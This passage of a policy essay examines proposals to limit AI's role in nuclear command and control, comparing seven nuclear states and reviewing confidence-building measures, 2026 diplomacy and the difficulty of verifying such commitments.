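### The Firebreaks project

The most organised attempt to turn such ideas into a usable list is Firebreaks, a project of the Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* calls earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to work with specialists to list specific policies, test them in tabletop exercises on American nuclear operations, and then ask experts on other nuclear states whether the policies would work there.

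Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association and says the project's coordinator informed his remarks, proposes some measures the menu might include. He wants the AI that helps with early warning to have no physical connection to launch authority. He would also forbid AI-assisted software from choosing targets for nuclear war plans or choosing new ones once a nuclear war has begun.

The physical separation would prevent a model from triggering a launch directly, but its output could still misinform the president. The limits on targeting, by contrast, would remove AI from part of the advice a leader receives.

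The partners' descriptions of the project contain no exercise results, so there is no evidence yet that its measures work. In November 2026 the Arms Control Association's magazine published two features on the subject. One, *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, has almost the same title as the project. The other, *AI and Nuclear Command*, argues that cooperative security agreements have to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

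### Whether the reforms suit other states

Most of the proposals come from American writers and concern American forces. The table compares seven states. Its warning times are approximate because they depend on where the missile is launched from.

| State | Warning time | Alert posture | Openness | Stated policy on nuclear AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Half an hour, less from submarines | Silo missiles ready to launch under attack | Highest | Human "in the loop" for informing and executing decisions (2026) |
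| Russia | Similar | Land missiles on alert, can launch on warning | Low | Human judgement plays a "decisive role" (2026) |
| China | Similar, less from India | Most warheads probably kept apart from missiles, but moving towards launch on warning | Low | Human control over the decision (2024) |
| Britain | Under half an hour | One submarine at sea, normally at several days' notice to fire | Medium | Human control over all critical actions (2022) |
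| France | Under half an hour | One submarine at sea, and aircraft | Medium | Same as Britain |
| India | About 5 to 15 minutes from Pakistan | Many warheads probably kept apart from missiles | Low | Humans should decide (2026) |
| Pakistan | About 5 to 15 minutes from India | Warheads probably kept apart from missiles | Low | Abstained on UN resolution 80/23 |

The nuclear powers' stated policies are less alike than they look. For *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) brought together experts from the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. All five states emphasise human oversight, but it is unclear how far they mean the same thing by it. They also see value in using AI for early detection and decision support, the uses most likely to mislead a leader.

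China's wording has changed since its 2024 statement with the United States. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, notes that a 2025 Chinese white paper refers to human control over "relevant weapon systems" without specifying nuclear ones. This may reflect loose drafting rather than a retreat from the 2024 position. SIPRI also found that India's official releases dealt mainly with uncrewed systems, although India has since publicly supported having humans make decisions on nuclear use.

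Britain and France need the proposed changes to doctrine least. Their submarines should survive an attack, and a British prime minister leaves sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government is destroyed, so nobody has to answer a warning within minutes. A fail-safe review in either country would do best to focus on communications with the submarines and on the intelligence that reaches the leader in the days before any decision.

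Russia's land-based missiles and half-hour timeline resemble America's, so the technical reforms should carry over well. Independent reviews would be harder to copy, because no Russian or Chinese legislature could force one on an unwilling leader, and reviewers might hesitate to embarrass the generals. But a leader in Moscow has as much reason as one in Washington to avoid launching on a false alarm, and could order a secret review for that reason alone.

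India and Pakistan have too little time for most of the procedures. The checks in the earlier illustration took two and a half minutes even when staff ran them in parallel, which is half the flight time of a missile that arrives in five minutes. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language account of Orlando's *Survival* article, quotes his warning that hypersonic weapons could cut the time for a decision to three minutes. India and Pakistan would gain more from storing warheads apart from missiles than from better checks on warnings, because separate storage makes a quick launch impossible.

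### Why one state's reforms leave it exposed

Suppose that the United States and Russia each have a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of launching on a false alarm, and that the country attacked would always retaliate. Either country's mistake would then destroy both, so each faces an annual risk of about 2 in 10,000. If the United States cut its own chance of error by 90 per cent, that risk would fall to 1.1 in 10,000. This is a large gain, but no further US reform could bring the risk below 1 in 10,000, because Russia's false alarms would remain.

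A state can also make its rival's false alarms more likely. One of Saltini's tabletop exercises concerned what happens when a country believes its adversary has put AI into nuclear command. That belief alone, true or not, could lead leaders to expect a faster attack and prepare for one.

India and Pakistan have already had the kind of accident that would test such beliefs. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed cruise missile, which landed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. The two militaries had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it about the launch. India publicly admitted the accident two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate, and it must have helped that the week was relatively calm. In May 2025 the two countries were exchanging strikes, and Kimball says India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. India denied hitting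 a nuclear site. The same accident would have been much more dangerous then, particularly if Pakistani officers had been relying on a model that had never been trained or tested on a stray missile.

### What states could show each other

Arms-control specialists call steps of this kind confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and contact without limiting weapons. The European Leadership Network suggests that states begin with voluntary exchanges on their principles for human control, notice of exercises involving autonomous systems, and fixed procedures for AI incidents. Most of these measures have a precedent.

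| Measure | What the other side learns | What stays secret | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of principles | Which decisions stay with people | Software and procedures | US-China statement, 2024 |
| Exchange on test practice | How testers look for failures | Results and data | Civil nuclear regulators' mock safety case |
| Notice of exercises | Dates and general type | The scenario | Vienna Document on conventional forces in Europe |
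| Hotline | That an event is not an attack | Its technical cause | Washington-Moscow link, 1963 |
| AI incident procedure | That a system has malfunctioned | Which model, and how it failed | US-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 |

The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is the best model for AI incidents. Each government promised to notify the other at once if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A short addition could cover AI-generated warnings that turned out to be false. An official could say "our system has reported an attack in error and we have disconnected it" without naming the software. But a government might be reluctant to admit this during a crisis, when its rival could see the admission as weakness or a trick.

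Exercises with false AI outputs are hard to announce to other states because they work only if the crew doesn't expect them. The ministry could tell a foreign government that an exercise would take place within a certain fortnight but keep the date from its own officers.

States have also shared warning data when they feared software faults. At the end of 1999 some officials worried that missile-warning systems might fail because computers would misread the year 2000. Russian officers spent the new year at an American base in Colorado, watching launch data alongside American officers so that either side could explain a false alarm. The two governments then agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but never did. The episode shows that rivals can sit in the same room and discuss a warning without giving away how their sensors work, though it doesn't show that the arrangement prevented a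 war, because nothing went badly wrong that new year.

Saltini proposes that governments discuss human control itself, and that experts meet unofficially to discuss technical subjects, such as practical ways of ensuring human oversight. Unofficial talks are easier to arrange, but the experts may not know what their own militaries have installed.

### Talks in 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly adopted the Rome Declaration, which does not bind any government. More than 200 people took part in the assembly, including laureates, policymakers and religious leaders, according to the European Leadership Network. The declaration calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, and for better crisis communications and fail-safe reviews. The reviews are meant to protect nuclear forces from "unauthorized control or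 manipulation by AI". Read narrowly, that would not cover a leader who believes an AI system's ordinary error.

Two months later the United States and China announced more practical measures. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that their summit had produced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. There is no public sign that either side has used the channel. It would help with a false missile warning only if it connected people who could reach the warning centres within minutes. An office that handles AI companies' accidents might not know whom to call.

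Officials from the five recognised nuclear powers have discussed doctrine informally since 2010 in their own forum, the P5 process. They met in New York in the week of 5 October, and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that none of the governments has described what they said. France, which chairs the process, had earlier named strategic risks, fissile material, nuclear testing and strategic stability as topics. AI could come under strategic risks, but France did not mention it.

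Suspicion over nuclear testing may crowd out other subjects. At a UN event on 8 October, a senior American official repeated the accusation that China had secretly tested a nuclear device in 2020. Accounts also differ on who first suggested that the two countries visit each other's nuclear sites. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* cites a source who said it was China, but Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had not proposed the visits.

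In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen. Höller (2026), in *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi*, had rated the chances of nuclear cuts as low. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) set a more modest test of whether the leaders would direct their diplomats and military experts to begin sustained talks. Their joint statement promised dialogue to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Vietnamese outlet Soha's *Ông Trump tiết lộ thỏa thuận đặc biệt*. The pledges quoted there don't mention AI, and promising dialogue falls short of directing officials to begin it.

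### Whether anyone could check

Lin's objection to a treaty, that no state can verify what another does with its software, applies to these measures too. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain why nuclear treaties were easier to verify. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI models, and researchers can't yet interpret neural networks well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

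Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House when the US-China statement came out, told ChinaTalk that he "wouldn't call it an agreement". Checking whether either country was keeping its word would require knowing how its military uses AI, which is a closely guarded secret.

Fakti's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* summarises Schwartz and Horowitz's warning that a government could also falsely claim to have automated its launch system. A rival could not easily disprove the claim. In Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment, British MPs were about 9 per cent more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated, so the bluff might work.

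The objection holds for declarations, and the United States should not relax its own safeguards just because Russia says that humans play a decisive role. But reviews, exercises, independent warning channels and a national ban on AI in warning systems protect the state that adopts them, even if every other state is lying about its own measures.

States can also check some promises easily without seeing any code. A state can observe whether its rival held an exercise in the fortnight it announced, and whether notice of a missile test arrived before the launch. The simplest case is the Washington-Moscow hotline, whose operators have traditionally exchanged test messages every hour, so either side would soon notice if nobody was answering.
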